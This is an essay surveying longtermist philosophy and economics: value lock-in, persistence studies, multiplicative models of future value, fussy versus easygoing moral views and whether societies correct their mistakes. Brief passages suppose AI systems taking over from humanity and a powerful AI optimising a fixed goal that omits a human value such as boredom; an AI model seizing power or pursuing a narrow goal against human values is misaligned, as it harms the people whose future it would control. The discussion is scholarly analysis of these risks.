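No political system in history has lasted nearly as long as the periods these arguments consider. The Soviet regime lasted 74 years after the 1917 revolution, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. 80,000 Hours finds that foreign enemies, resistance at home and failed successions have kept any oppressive regime from surviving unchanged for much more than a century. Democratic rules often don't last either. Most written constitutions adopted since 1789 have lasted less than two decades.

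The institutions that have lasted for centuries mostly survived by changing. The United States has had the same constitution since 1789, but has amended it to abolish slavery and to stop states from denying women the vote. The Catholic Church is far older, and in 1965 it endorsed a right to religious freedom that earlier popes had condemned. Both show that an institution's name, offices and texts can last while the values behind them change a great deal.

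Destroying a set of values has been easier than preserving one. MacAskill describes the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The campaign killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229. Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350 and never returned as a major religion. But nobody knows how different the modern world would be if Catharism had survived, so even this is weak evidence that destroying a set of values has a lasting effect on how well the world goes.

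Economists have looked for subtler traces of the past in persistence studies, which compare a present outcome across many places, such as income or social attitudes, with some feature of the same places centuries ago. Well-known studies connect early use of the plough with women's rights today, medieval massacres of Jews with support for the Nazis, and the slave trade with poverty in modern Africa. Many report very strong statistical relationships, usually measured by a t-statistic, which is the size of an estimated effect divided by its standard error. If there were no effect, a t-statistic beyond 2 in either direction would normally occur about 5% of the time. Persistence studies routinely report values of 4, 5 or more.

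Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, argued that geography could explain many of these figures. Neighbouring towns tend to be alike, so 200 towns may provide much less information than 200 unrelated cases. Income and medieval heresy trials both cluster by region, and the two patterns can line up by accident.

Kelly tested this by scattering 200 points over a square and giving each two unrelated random values that were similar at nearby points. When the similarity mostly disappeared within a tenth of the square's width, about 20% of the comparisons produced a t-statistic beyond 2. When it extended over three-tenths of the width, nearly half did, and a result needed a t-statistic of 5.5 to be as unusual as 2 is supposed to be.

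Kelly then examined 27 persistence studies from four leading journals and replaced their historical variables with artificial noise. The noise explained the modern outcome better than the real history did in 53% of simulations for the study of medieval massacres, but in only 1% for a study of Africa's slave trades. He judged that about a quarter of the results were robust. He stressed that he had tested only a leading result from each study, usually without most of its control variables, and wasn't trying to disprove any of them.

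Kelly's later work was less favourable to persistence. *Understanding Persistence* found that in 25 studies, basic checks for geographical trends typically cut the size of the effect by more than half. Conley and Kelly (2024), in a new paper that reuses the title *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, examined 30 studies with their full sets of control variables and a new correction for geography. Only two effects remained significant at the 5% level, and two more at the 10% level. If none of the 30 effects existed, chance alone would make about three significant at the 10% level.

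The effects may still exist. Conley and Kelly say the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial, and that we can't tell which from the available data. But even real effects would offer little hope to someone who wants to improve the distant future, because the first farmers to use ploughs did not intend to influence women's rights thousands of years later and could not have predicted that they would.

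### Whether everything washes out

Persistence scepticism is the view that almost everything people do now will eventually stop mattering, with extinction as the main exception. Wars, revolutions and constitutions change the next century, but later events outweigh their effects. If this is right, a constitution written in 1890 could not be made permanent, and people who care about the distant future should try to prevent extinction and leave the quality of civilisation to those who live in it.

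Forethought replies that a period of constant change need not go on forever, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably but always comes to rest in one slot. Societies have kept changing because rulers die, children differ from their parents, inventions upset existing powers and rivals invade. AGI could end the turnover caused by rulers' deaths and by differences between generations. Inventions would stop upsetting existing powers if civilisation ever discovered nearly every useful technology, and a single world power or unbeatable defences would end invasions. This is a good reason not to assume that change will continue indefinitely, but it doesn't show that change will end soon, since nobody has ever seen these sources of change disappear.

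MacAskill also doubts that extinction is a special case. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. If both chances were 50%, there would be a 75% chance that another civilisation would replace ours. If that civilisation were as good as ours, preventing extinction would be worth only a quarter as much as it first appears. A sceptic can accept this and still put extinction first, because the remaining loss would still be enormous.

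The argument is harder to make for sceptics who also want to prevent AI systems from taking over. The AI systems would then probably build a civilisation of their own. To claim that it would be worse than a human one, the sceptic has to predict how the quality of the distant future depends on who wins power this century. MacAskill sees no clear reason to trust that prediction but refuse to compare a world led by the United States with one led by China.

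*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that events this century could have lasting effects that might easily have gone another way. But it objects that MacAskill gives no evidence that these effects would change the future's expected value in a predictable direction. Suppose a permanent constitution is equally likely to be worth 0.1 or 0.5, and nobody can influence which. Adopting it would remove the uncertainty, but the expected value beforehand would still be 0.3.

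The objection shows that lock-in makes long-term planning worthwhile only if someone can also tell the better constitution from the worse one and improve its chances. Raising the odds of the better one from 50% to 60% would add 0.04 in expected value. MacAskill gives some reasons to expect particular effects. People who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and a dictator need never listen to an opposing argument. These are plausible guesses about extreme cases. Choosing between two decent constitutions with different flaws is much harder, as the government of 1890 would have found.

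### New evidence and random choices

An AGI with fixed goals might still change its behaviour as it learned more about the world. Suppose it enforces a permanent constitution that forbids cruelty to any creature that can suffer. If scientists later found that insects suffer, the AGI would have to protect insects, even though the constitution's text had not changed. New evidence could also change what a concept means. People in 1890 knew what a "person" was, but they never had to decide whether two copies of one mind were two people. After thousands of such decisions, the AGI might be following a rule that its makers would barely recognise.

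A government that wanted to prevent this could give the original AGI a veto over new interpretations. The original would then have to understand the new evidence, and learning about it might change its concepts too. If it learned nothing, it could become easy to deceive. This tension makes a rigid lock-in harder to maintain while civilisation is still making discoveries than once there is little left to discover. It also favours a constitution that protects "any creature that can suffer" over one that protects only "human beings", because the first can improve as knowledge grows in ways the second can't.

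Chance offers another way out. Rational agents sometimes choose at random, because an opponent can exploit anything predictable. Police who patrol the same street every night at nine teach burglars to come at ten. If an AGI randomised its patrols, rebels might occasionally get lucky. Suppose that this gave them a one-in-a-million chance of success each year. Over a million years, the chance of at least one success would be

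$$1 - \left(1 - 10^{-6}\right)^{10^6} \approx 0.63$$

A careful enforcer would randomise only between safe options, just as police can vary their patrol routes without leaving law enforcement to chance. It might reduce the rebels' chance of success to one in a trillion a year, which would make them very unlikely to succeed even over billions of years. Small risks matter over such periods, but the possibility that lock-in would eventually end would be little help to a society that had to live under it for 100 million years.

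### Letting good values drift away

Refusing to make anything permanent is risky too. Value drift, the gradual change in the values that guide a person or a society, can be for better or worse. People usually approve of their own values, so they would probably see progress wherever drift had taken them. The changes since 1890 look mostly like progress to us, and the inhabitants of Huxley's World State would think that their society was an improvement on ours.

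We have better reasons than our own approval to trust some changes in values. For example, free speech and voting helped end segregation. These freedoms are not guaranteed to last. 80,000 Hours reports that every country was an autocracy before 1849 by the standards of the research institute V-Dem, and that more than half are now democracies. It also reports that the world has become slightly less democratic over the past 20 years.

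MacAskill points out that leaving values open can seem morally reckless because opposing values might later win. A democrat would not want to risk a fascist takeover in some later century, and a fascist would have the same worry about democracy returning. Anyone who has power and believes in a cause therefore has a motive to make their values permanent, even if those values are wrong.

Suppose a society could make a constitution worth 0.2 permanent. If it waits, it will eventually reach a future worth either 0.8 or nothing, so waiting is better if the chance of the good outcome is above 25%. That chance falls the longer the society waits, because it has to stop every group that tries to seize permanent control. If there were a 2% risk in each century that somebody would impose a worthless system forever, the chance of avoiding this for 5,000 years would be only about 36%.

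In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson disagrees with MacAskill about value lock-in but supports his call for more experiments with policies and institutions. If different countries tried different arrangements, people could see which ones worked before any became universal. Such experiments would do less to help animals and other victims who can't speak for themselves.

A society might instead make only a few protections permanent and leave everything else open. Germany's 1949 constitution, written after the Nazis destroyed an earlier democracy, forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. Permanent rights to speak, vote and criticise the government would help later generations correct their other mistakes. But even these rights depend on assumptions about who should have them. A rule giving every adult mind one equal vote would have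 been a great improvement on the laws of 1890. If that rule were permanent, though, nobody could change it once digital minds began to outnumber humans by copying themselves.

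## How one flaw can cost most of the value

An otherwise excellent constitution might contain one serious mistake, such as a rule that permanently gives every mind one equal vote. Whether that mistake destroys 5% of the future's value or 95% depends partly on how the things that make a future good combine. If they add up, a civilisation that gets nine out of ten of them right keeps about nine-tenths of the value. But if they multiply, a single factor close to zero brings the total value close to zero.

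On the total view, some of the factors that determine a future's value multiply together. Total wellbeing is the number of beings times the average length of their lives times their average wellbeing per year. If a civilisation filled every reachable galaxy with beings whose wellbeing was zero, the total would be zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that views that give less weight to size may have a similar structure, with factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity. On such a view, a future full of happy, free beings could fall far short of the best if they were all clones, and so could a future full of happy, diverse beings who lacked freedom.

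A future with one serious flaw can be compared to a person who has good health, money and friends but suffers from severe depression. Fixing that one problem would give them an excellent life, but with it their wellbeing may be closer to that of a median life. This is a large loss, though a median life is worth far more than nothing. The comparison therefore supports combining the components of a future's value in a way that falls between adding and multiplying them.

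### A model with five factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the multiplicative case with a toy model. Draw five independent numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and multiply them to get the value of the future. The mean is $(1/2)^5$, or about 0.03. The chance that the product exceeds some value $x$ is

$$1 - x\sum_{k=0}^{4}\frac{(-\ln x)^k}{k!}$$

The essay treats the 99.9th percentile of this distribution, about 0.48, as the best feasible future. Averaging the same five numbers instead of multiplying them gives a very different result.

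| | Product of the factors | Average of the factors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Median | 0.009 | 0.50 |
| 75th percentile | 0.034 | 0.59 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Share of futures that reach half the 99.9th percentile | 1.6% | 69% |

Whether mostly-great futures are rare or common depends only on whether one multiplies or averages the same five draws. The essay formally defines a best feasible future using the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64 for the product and 0.92 for the average. By that standard, 0.6% of futures are mostly great if one multiplies the factors and 62% if one averages them.

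The pessimistic result depends on how likely low factors are, as well as on multiplying the factors together. In the model, a factor of 0.03 is as likely as a factor of 0.97. If each factor were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.8 and 1, the mean product would be about 0.59, and well over nine in ten futures would be mostly great. Someone who expects a rich and free society to do fairly well on every factor could therefore accept the multiplication and still be optimistic.

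This result also depends on the factors being independent. If all five always had the same value, perhaps because one habit of careful reflection determined them all, the mean product would rise from 1/32 to 1/6, and about 13% of futures would be mostly great. Each factor's average would stay the same, but good decisions would occur together more often, and so would bad ones.

Adding more factors lowers the value of the average future. With 20 factors, the mean falls to about one in a million and the 99.9th percentile to about 0.00013. The average future is then worth about 0.7% of the best feasible one, compared with 6.5% with five factors. Nobody knows how many independent ways there are to lose most of the value, and the number depends on how finely one divides them up.

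The model also fits a single world society better than a universe divided among many independent groups, whose luck would average out. If 10,000 equal groups each drew their own five factors, their total value would almost certainly be close to 0.03 of what perfect scores would give. The 99.99th percentile would be only about 0.033, so nearly every future would count as near-best by the essay's definition. A future's score relative to the best feasible one therefore depends on how much outcomes can vary as well as on how much good is missing.

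### When a factor can be negative

The toy model leaves out futures worse than extinction, such as ones where settlers fill planets with miserable wild animals or run trillions of suffering programs. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the EA Forum, Moorhouse says that he and MacAskill left them out to keep their argument focused. They don't think such futures are very unlikely or safe to ignore.

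It makes more sense to let only one factor, such as average wellbeing, go below zero and to treat the others as multipliers than to let every factor range from −1 to 1. Two negative numbers have a positive product, so if every factor could be negative, a future with both widespread misery and widespread oppression could score well. If average wellbeing alone were uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the mean value of the future would be zero, and survival would be no better in expectation than extinction. If it were uniformly distributed between −0.2 and 1, the mean would be 0.4 × 1/16, or 0.025, which is only slightly below the original figure.

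Allowing wellbeing to be negative also changes what one should try to improve. In the original model, making civilisation larger or longer-lasting always helps, but if wellbeing is negative, it makes the future worse.

### Yudkowsky's "Value is Fragile"

Yudkowsky made an earlier version of the argument in his essay "Value is Fragile" (2009). He claimed that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by something that has reliably inherited human values in detail. Human values have many parts, and he thought losing just one of several crucial parts would remove almost all of the future's value.

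Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. Suppose a powerful AI system has nearly all human values but no preference for variety. It might work out which experience is best and then repeat it until the stars burn out. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as qualities for which the loss of any one would remove most of the future's expected value.

Part of the danger comes from optimisation. If a system's goal leaves something out, the system will give up all of it for even a tiny gain in what the goal includes. An ordinary society that undervalued variety would probably still have some, because its members would want different things and nobody would be trying to maximise one quantity everywhere. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore more convincing for a single system pursuing a fixed goal than for a merely careless civilisation.

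His example also assumes that variety is good in itself. Many hedonists would see nothing wrong with repeating the best possible experience, and might object to replacing some repetitions with worse experiences for the sake of variety.

### Fussy views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view fussy if few likely futures come close to the best feasible one, and easygoing if many do. They test a view against the futures humanity might reach if it survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about the very best outcomes. They suggest calling a view fussy if fewer than about 1% of these futures are mostly great. In the five-factor model, the share is 1.6% or 0.6%, depending on which percentile represents the best feasible future, so the model can fall on either side of that threshold.

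Views on which value grows in proportion to resources are clearly fussy. On these linear views, a mostly-great future must use most of the reachable galaxies and use them well. A civilisation that controls 80% of all resources and gets 60% of the possible value from each unit achieves only 48% of the value it could have. Each region adds value independently of the others, so some arrangement of matter and energy must produce the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill say this arrangement could be a planet that lasts for ages, or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

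They consider a utilitarian who aims for infinite value as a possible escape. People would try the most promising methods first, so each extra galaxy would add less to the chance of success than the one before, and half of all resources might be nearly as good as all of them. But the view would still be fussy, because the future would have to pursue a very unusual project.

On linear views, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is also far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people find such conclusions unbelievable, which is one of the main reasons to think value has an upper limit.

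### An upper limit for the whole universe

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a simple view of this kind. Add up everyone's wellbeing and apply a function $f$ that always rises but levels off:

$$V = f\left(\sum_i w_i\right)$$

Doubling a population adds a lot of value when it is small but very little when it is enormous, so a common-sense utopia could be close to the maximum possible value.

If the sum covers the whole universe, it includes any aliens, however far away. Strangely, how much good someone can do today then depends on how well life went in ancient societies and on other planets. Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that such a broad sum makes the view linear in practice, because humanity can add only a tiny amount to such a large total, and a short stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight.

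That argument works for some curves and fails for others. Suppose we measure wellbeing in units of one common-sense utopia, aliens have already created a billion units, and humanity could add up to a thousand. If $f(w) = w/(w+1)$, adding 500 units achieves almost exactly half of the value humanity could add, as on a linear view. If $f(w) = \tanh(w)$, the example that *Beyond Existential Risk* gives, adding a single unit achieves about 86% of it. The total value humanity could add would be unimaginably small in absolute terms, but most of it would be easy to secure. For a curve like tanh to be linear in practice, the wellbeing humanity could add must be small compared with the distance over which the curve's slope changes substantially, not just small compared with the wellbeing aliens have created.

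Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a broader result about views that do not simply add up wellbeing. When there is a large enough background population that our choices can't affect, many of these views come to agree with some additive view. Average utilitarianism is an example. If $N$ background beings have an average wellbeing of $a$, adding $n$ beings with wellbeing $w$ changes the average by

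$$\frac{n(w-a)}{N+n} \approx \frac{n}{N}(w-a)$$

when $N$ is much larger than $n$. Each new being then counts for the amount by which its wellbeing exceeds $a$, just as on a critical-level view. If the background average were 5, a trillion new lives at 8 would be a million times as good as a million such lives. People who adopt average utilitarianism because they don't care about the size of civilisation may therefore have to care about it after all.

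Tarsney and Thomas argue that real background populations may be large enough for this to matter in practice. The background includes any beings our choices can't affect, so it doesn't have to include aliens. But an average utilitarian still has to guess how well the background beings are doing. If their average welfare were 9, adding the same trillion lives would make things worse.

### An upper limit on what humanity adds

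Someone who wants an easygoing view could instead ignore the rest of the universe and limit only the value of what humanity contributes. This leads to odd choices between risky plans. Suppose aliens are equally likely to have created 0 or 10 units of value, and a human contribution of 10 units is close to the limit. A steady plan adds 10 units in either case, so the universe ends up with 10 or 20. An uneven plan adds 20.1 units if the aliens created nothing and 0.1 if they created 10, so the universe ends up with 20.1 or 10.1. The uneven plan's totals are plainly better, but on this view the steady plan is better, because a contribution of 20.1 counts for little more than one of 10.

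Even if one accepts such choices, much depends on how the view combines good and bad things. The limit can apply to each separately, so that $g$ units of good and $b$ units of bad have a value of $f(g) + f(-b)$, or it can apply to the difference between them, which gives $f(g - b)$.

Suppose humanity fills all $10^{22}$ star systems within reach. Each good system is as good as a common-sense utopia, and each bad one is as bad as a common-sense utopia is good. Let $f(x) = x/(1+|x|)$, so one common-sense utopia is worth 0.5.

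| Bad star systems | Value if the view counts goods and bads separately | Value if the view subtracts bads first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

On the separate method, one bad system out of $10^{22}$ removes half the value of an otherwise perfect universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the same proportion of the world's total wealth, which is about $400 trillion, would be roughly four millionths of a cent. The limit on good things is easy to reach, but further good systems then add almost no value, so they can't make up for even a little misery. On this view, a near-best future therefore has to eliminate almost all bad things, but it doesn't have to use all resources.

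Subtracting bads from goods before applying the limit on value gives a truly easygoing view, since a civilisation can contain a great deal of suffering and still be close to the limit. But it can also make a tiny change matter enormously. If a universe contained millions of galaxies of misery and exactly enough happiness to balance them, its value would be zero, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would raise the value to 0.5 and make the whole future mostly great.

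The other problem is what happens below zero. *Beyond Existential Risk* asks readers to imagine a future in which the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. A version with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, so there is probably no lower limit on value, or only a very distant one. If the worst feasible future filled $10^{22}$ star systems with suffering, it would be about $10^{22}$ times as bad as a common-sense utopia is good. Any chance of it greater than about one in $10^{22}$ would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation. A view that seemed attractive because it treated common-sense utopia as nearly perfect might therefore recommend extinction. (It might not if aliens would otherwise settle the same region and were more likely to fill it with suffering.)

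Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are a narrow and rather implausible group. They make a good case that each such view has a serious problem, but linear views also have serious problems, including that they endorse gambling on a 0.001% chance of a near-best future. We can't tell how likely the correct view is to be fussy by counting how many kinds of view are fussy. Someone could reasonably keep the easygoing view and accept its odd results if they are more certain that common-sense utopia is nearly ideal than they are of any principle about adding goods and bads.

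### Whether the best uses of resources are far better than the rest

A linear view is fussier the more the best use of resources outperforms the uses people are likely to choose. *Beyond Existential Risk* examines a strong claim about this gap, a claim it calls the extremity of the best. Roughly, the claim is that the most efficient uses of resources produce over a thousand times as much value per unit as the average of other uses with positive value.

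The claim should be judged against the futures people are likely to choose, since they will decide what to do with their resources. *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects the argument that the claim holds because nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. Nearly all possible arrangements of matter also fail to be cars, yet General Motors makes cars.

Assuming hedonism, reports of extreme experiences are some evidence for a large gap. Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the happiness he felt during epileptic episodes were worth ten years of life. If he meant five seconds, that happiness was about 60 million times as good per second as ordinary life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect he was exaggerating.

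Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, propose that the most intense pleasures and pains people can have are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. Rating happiness from 0 to 10, as is common, implies a range of about tenfold. In a pilot survey, they asked 97 adults to compare their most intense experience with their second most intense, for both pleasure and pain. More than half said the top experience was at least twice as intense. Over 85% described a larger gap than their own ratings on a 0–10 scale implied.

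If each experience were half as intense as the one above it, seven steps would span a more than hundredfold range. But the survey asked only about the top two experiences, and the gaps may shrink quickly further down. Participants also had to remember rare events and put numbers on feelings people don't normally measure. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call their support for the hypothesis tentative and suggest that the 0–10 scale may work well for everyday feelings while understating the differences between extreme ones. Even a hundredfold range between the mildest and most intense human pleasures would not show that the best use of resources is a thousand times better than the average one.

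Research on perception gives some reason to expect a smaller range. People's perception of light, sound and weight roughly follows the Weber–Fechner law, under which the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. If making a light ten times as bright adds one step of perceived brightness, making it a hundred times as bright adds only two. Some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings follow a similar pattern. If a stronger stimulus also takes more energy, a civilisation seeking the most pleasure might do better to create many moderate pleasures than a few extreme ones.

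*Beyond Existential Risk* points out that pleasure might rise slowly within each kind of experience but differ enormously between kinds. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, but holding even one may be many times better than eating ice cream.

The paper also offers a choice between ten years in which every moment is as good as the best experience of your life so far, and three days of the best possible experience followed by a neutral existence for the rest of the ten years. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so preferring the ten good years implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as your own best. Most people would probably prefer the ten good years, but they have to judge an experience they have never had and may be unable to imagine.

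Human limits may also be a poor guide to what other minds could feel. An animal can die in a few minutes and lose all its chances of having offspring, but it can't gain nearly as much in that time. The selection pressure for terrible pain was therefore stronger than for overwhelming joy. A designed mind might be able to feel joys as intense as the worst human pains.

Other theories of wellbeing give us even less basis for comparison. Nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is a thousand times better than enjoying an ordinary sunset. *Beyond Existential Risk* therefore recommends agnosticism about how much better the best things are than ordinary good ones.

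Moorhouse and MacAskill are more confident that the gap is large, but their conclusion would hold even if it were much smaller than a thousandfold. On a linear view, if people use nearly all resources only a third as well as possible, the future is already well short of mostly great. A thousandfold gap matters for Dichotomy, which requires ordinary futures to be worth almost nothing. One can therefore be unsure how much better the best uses of resources are and still think that linear views are fussy.

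### Averaging across moral views

Few people are certain which of these views is correct. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who divides their confidence equally among three utilitarian views. One has no limits on value, one has both an upper and a lower limit, and one has only an upper limit.

| Outcome | No limits | Upper and lower limits | Upper limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
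| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average value of common-sense utopia is

$$\frac{0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8}{3} \approx 0.53$$

so it just qualifies as mostly great. This verdict depends on the person's exact degree of confidence. If they put more than 37.5% on the view with no limits, and divided the rest between the other two, the average would fall below 0.5.

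It depends even more on the decision to give the best feasible future a value of 1 on every view. That choice assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same size on all three views. Nothing in the views requires this, because multiplying all of a view's numbers by 10,000 doesn't change how it ranks gambles.

Moorhouse and MacAskill object that fixing the scale this way gives absurd results when people learn about the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought. If the reachable part turned out to be a billion times larger, the best feasible future on the view with no limits would be about a billion times better. Keeping its value at 1 would make every benefit of a fixed size count for a billionth as much as before. It seems strange that discovering more galaxies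 should make the one view on which all of them matter almost irrelevant to ordinary decisions.

Another option is to compare the views in pairs. The view with no limits and the view with only an upper limit both treat suffering as bad in proportion to its amount, so they arguably agree about how bad the worst feasible future is. Making them agree in the table requires multiplying every number in the "No limits" column by 10,000. The best feasible future then has an average value of about 3,334 across the three views, and common-sense utopia about 0.87. A person whose confidence in each view has not changed would now value common-sense utopia at only about 0.00026 of the best feasible future.

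Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two plans to show how this could affect a decision. Suppose eutopia is the best feasible future and dystopia the worst. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. On the original scale, the cautious plan is worth 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333, which is far worse than extinction. With the pairwise comparison, the ambitious plan is about ten times as good as the cautious one.

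A third method rescales the views so that each has the same variance across possible outcomes, which prevents any view from treating everything as higher-stakes than the others do. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that this puts the cautious plan slightly ahead of the other. They think the more plausible methods give extra weight to the view with no limits for outcomes better than extinction, but they don't draw firm conclusions. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that philosophers have not agreed on a method, or even on whether comparing stakes across views means anything. The 0.53 is therefore a useful illustration rather than an estimate of how good common-sense utopia would be.

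Methods that favour extreme views call for caution, partly because someone can always think of a more extreme view. Suppose someone gives 90% probability to the best use of resources being 10 times as good as a typical use, 9% to its being 1,000 times as good, and 0.9% to its being 100,000 times as good. If a typical use has the same value on every view, these views contribute 9, 90 and 900 to the expected value of the best use. Each view is a tenth as likely as the one before but contributes ten times as much. If the pattern continued, the least likely views would dominate every decision and the expected value would be infinite.

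### Refusing to add value up

Some philosophers reject adding up gains and losses across people. In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), John Taurek imagined having a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. He said he would toss a coin, to give each person an equal chance. If the five die, each loses one life, but nobody suffers a loss five times as large, and Taurek denied that the separate losses add up to something worse.

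T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that many people's small pleasures can't justify serious pain for one person. In his example, a man in a television station is getting painful electric shocks, and rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks it would be wrong to leave him there until the match ends, however many millions of people are watching. Unlike Taurek, though, Scanlon lets numbers count when the harms are similar.

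Philippa Foot questioned whether it makes sense to call a state of affairs good or bad from no particular point of view. If she was right, the future may not have an overall value that one flaw could reduce.

Tarsney and Thomas's result gives Taurek no reason to change his mind, because it applies to views that rank whole populations by their combined or average wellbeing. But if we refuse, as he does, to add up different people's wellbeing, a future in which a billion people are in agony is no worse than one in which a single person, not among the billion, is in the same agony. Most people find that much harder to accept than the claim that an empty galaxy is no great loss.

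In the discussion thread, Moorhouse describes a more moderate way to resist the large numbers. Someone might be satisfied if their own part of the universe were the way they wanted and the rest contained nothing morally repugnant. This person doesn't care about unused galaxies, so many more futures count as great for them. Moorhouse thinks views like this may be harder to defend than they first appear, but not hopeless.

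People who reject adding up value across lives can still object to many of the flaws that could spoil a future. They may think it wrong to own a conscious program or stunt an embryo because of the harm to that individual. They have much less reason to object to a civilisation that stays small, because staying small wrongs nobody.

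## Whether a surviving society would correct its mistakes

If one flaw can remove most of a future's value, how well the future goes depends heavily on whether later generations would find and fix it. They might succeed even if the best futures are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, just as engineers build aircraft although almost no arrangement of metal can fly. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, makes this comparison and examines how likely people are to aim at the best futures and reach them.

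### Reasons to expect improvement

Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this idea to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that pass close enough while others escape. Similarly, there may be a "basin of attraction" around the best futures, so that any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%. A pleasant but limited society would then be a stage on the way to something far better, and long-term planners could concentrate on getting humanity into that basin.

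Recent history gives some support to the idea that a surviving society would correct its mistakes. Over the past few centuries, most countries have abolished slavery and let women vote. In the World Values Survey, which has polled people in many countries since the 1980s, people move away from traditional values and care more about self-expression as their societies grow richer. Even dictators now hold elections to look democratic, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago. If education and open argument caused these changes, more of both should bring further improvement.

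Another argument concerns people who want to do whatever is right, even if it differs from what they now believe. Philosophers call this wanting to do good *de dicto*. Someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows may never agree, however much they learn about farming, but if both want to help whichever animals matter most, each has a reason to listen to the other.

Suppose one person is 80% confident that a moral theory is true and another is only 20% confident. Both then find an argument that they consider ten times as likely to exist if the theory is true as if it is false. By the standard rule for updating probabilities, their confidence rises to about 98% and 71%. A second, equally strong argument would raise it to 99.8% and 96%. The economist Robert Aumann proved a related result in 1976. If two rational people start with the same probabilities and each knows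 the other's current opinion, knows that the other knows it, and so on, they can't disagree.

The very rich may also run out of selfish uses for their money. Suppose a person's preferences fit the formula

$$U = f(x) + g(y)$$

where $U$ measures how satisfied they are with an outcome, $x$ is what they spend on themselves, and $y$ is what they spend on moral causes. The function $f$ levels off, because a tenth house improves someone's life much less than the first. The function $g$ keeps rising steadily, because saving a thousandth child matters as much as saving the first. Economists call such preferences quasilinear.

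For example, let $f(x) = 1{,}000{,}000 \ln x$ and $g(y) = y$, with both amounts in dollars a year. An extra dollar of selfish spending adds $1{,}000{,}000/x$ to $U$, and an extra dollar of moral spending always adds 1. This person spends the first million dollars on themselves and everything above that on moral causes. If they cared a thousandth as much about morality, they would spend the first billion on themselves.

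| Yearly income | Share spent on moral causes | Share if they cared a thousandth as much |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0% | 0% |
| $10 million | 90% | 0% |
| $1 billion | 99.9% | 0% |
| $1 trillion | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

If technology made people millions or billions of times richer, even those with only a faint wish to do good could end up using nearly all of their resources for it.

### Rich people with other plans

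Selfish wishes don't always level off. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want to keep collecting galaxies. Rivalry can also keep selfish spending growing. One person's wish to be the richest in the world can be satisfied, but two people with that wish could keep trying to overtake each other forever.

Billionaires' current giving offers a rough check on the argument. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* estimates their total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. But they reinvest most of their income, so giving may be 20–50% of what they spend, and some may plan to give much more later. These figures are weak evidence against the argument, but they suggest that great wealth is not enough to make most people devote their fortunes to moral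 causes.

Unselfish spending can also go to the wrong things. A person with a trillion dollars and a steady desire to honour a god might build temples on every planet within reach. The formula implies only that a rich person will eventually spend most of their resources on desires that don't level off, whatever those desires are for.

### Rulers who would rather not know

An immortal dictator could learn exactly which futures are best and still prefer one that glorifies him. Some readers of early drafts told Moorhouse and MacAskill that even a global dictator would probably work out what is good and then bring it about, but this requires the dictator to care about what is good.

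Philosophers disagree about whether someone can sincerely believe an act is wrong and have no desire to avoid it. Externalists think this is possible, while internalists think a sincere moral belief always brings some motivation with it. If internalists are right, moral arguments could change what a selfish ruler wants, which is hopeful but also gives the ruler a reason to avoid hearing them. As *Beyond Existential Risk* points out, rulers who expected an argument to change their minds could arrange never to hear it. They could also irreversibly commit their resources to their present plans.

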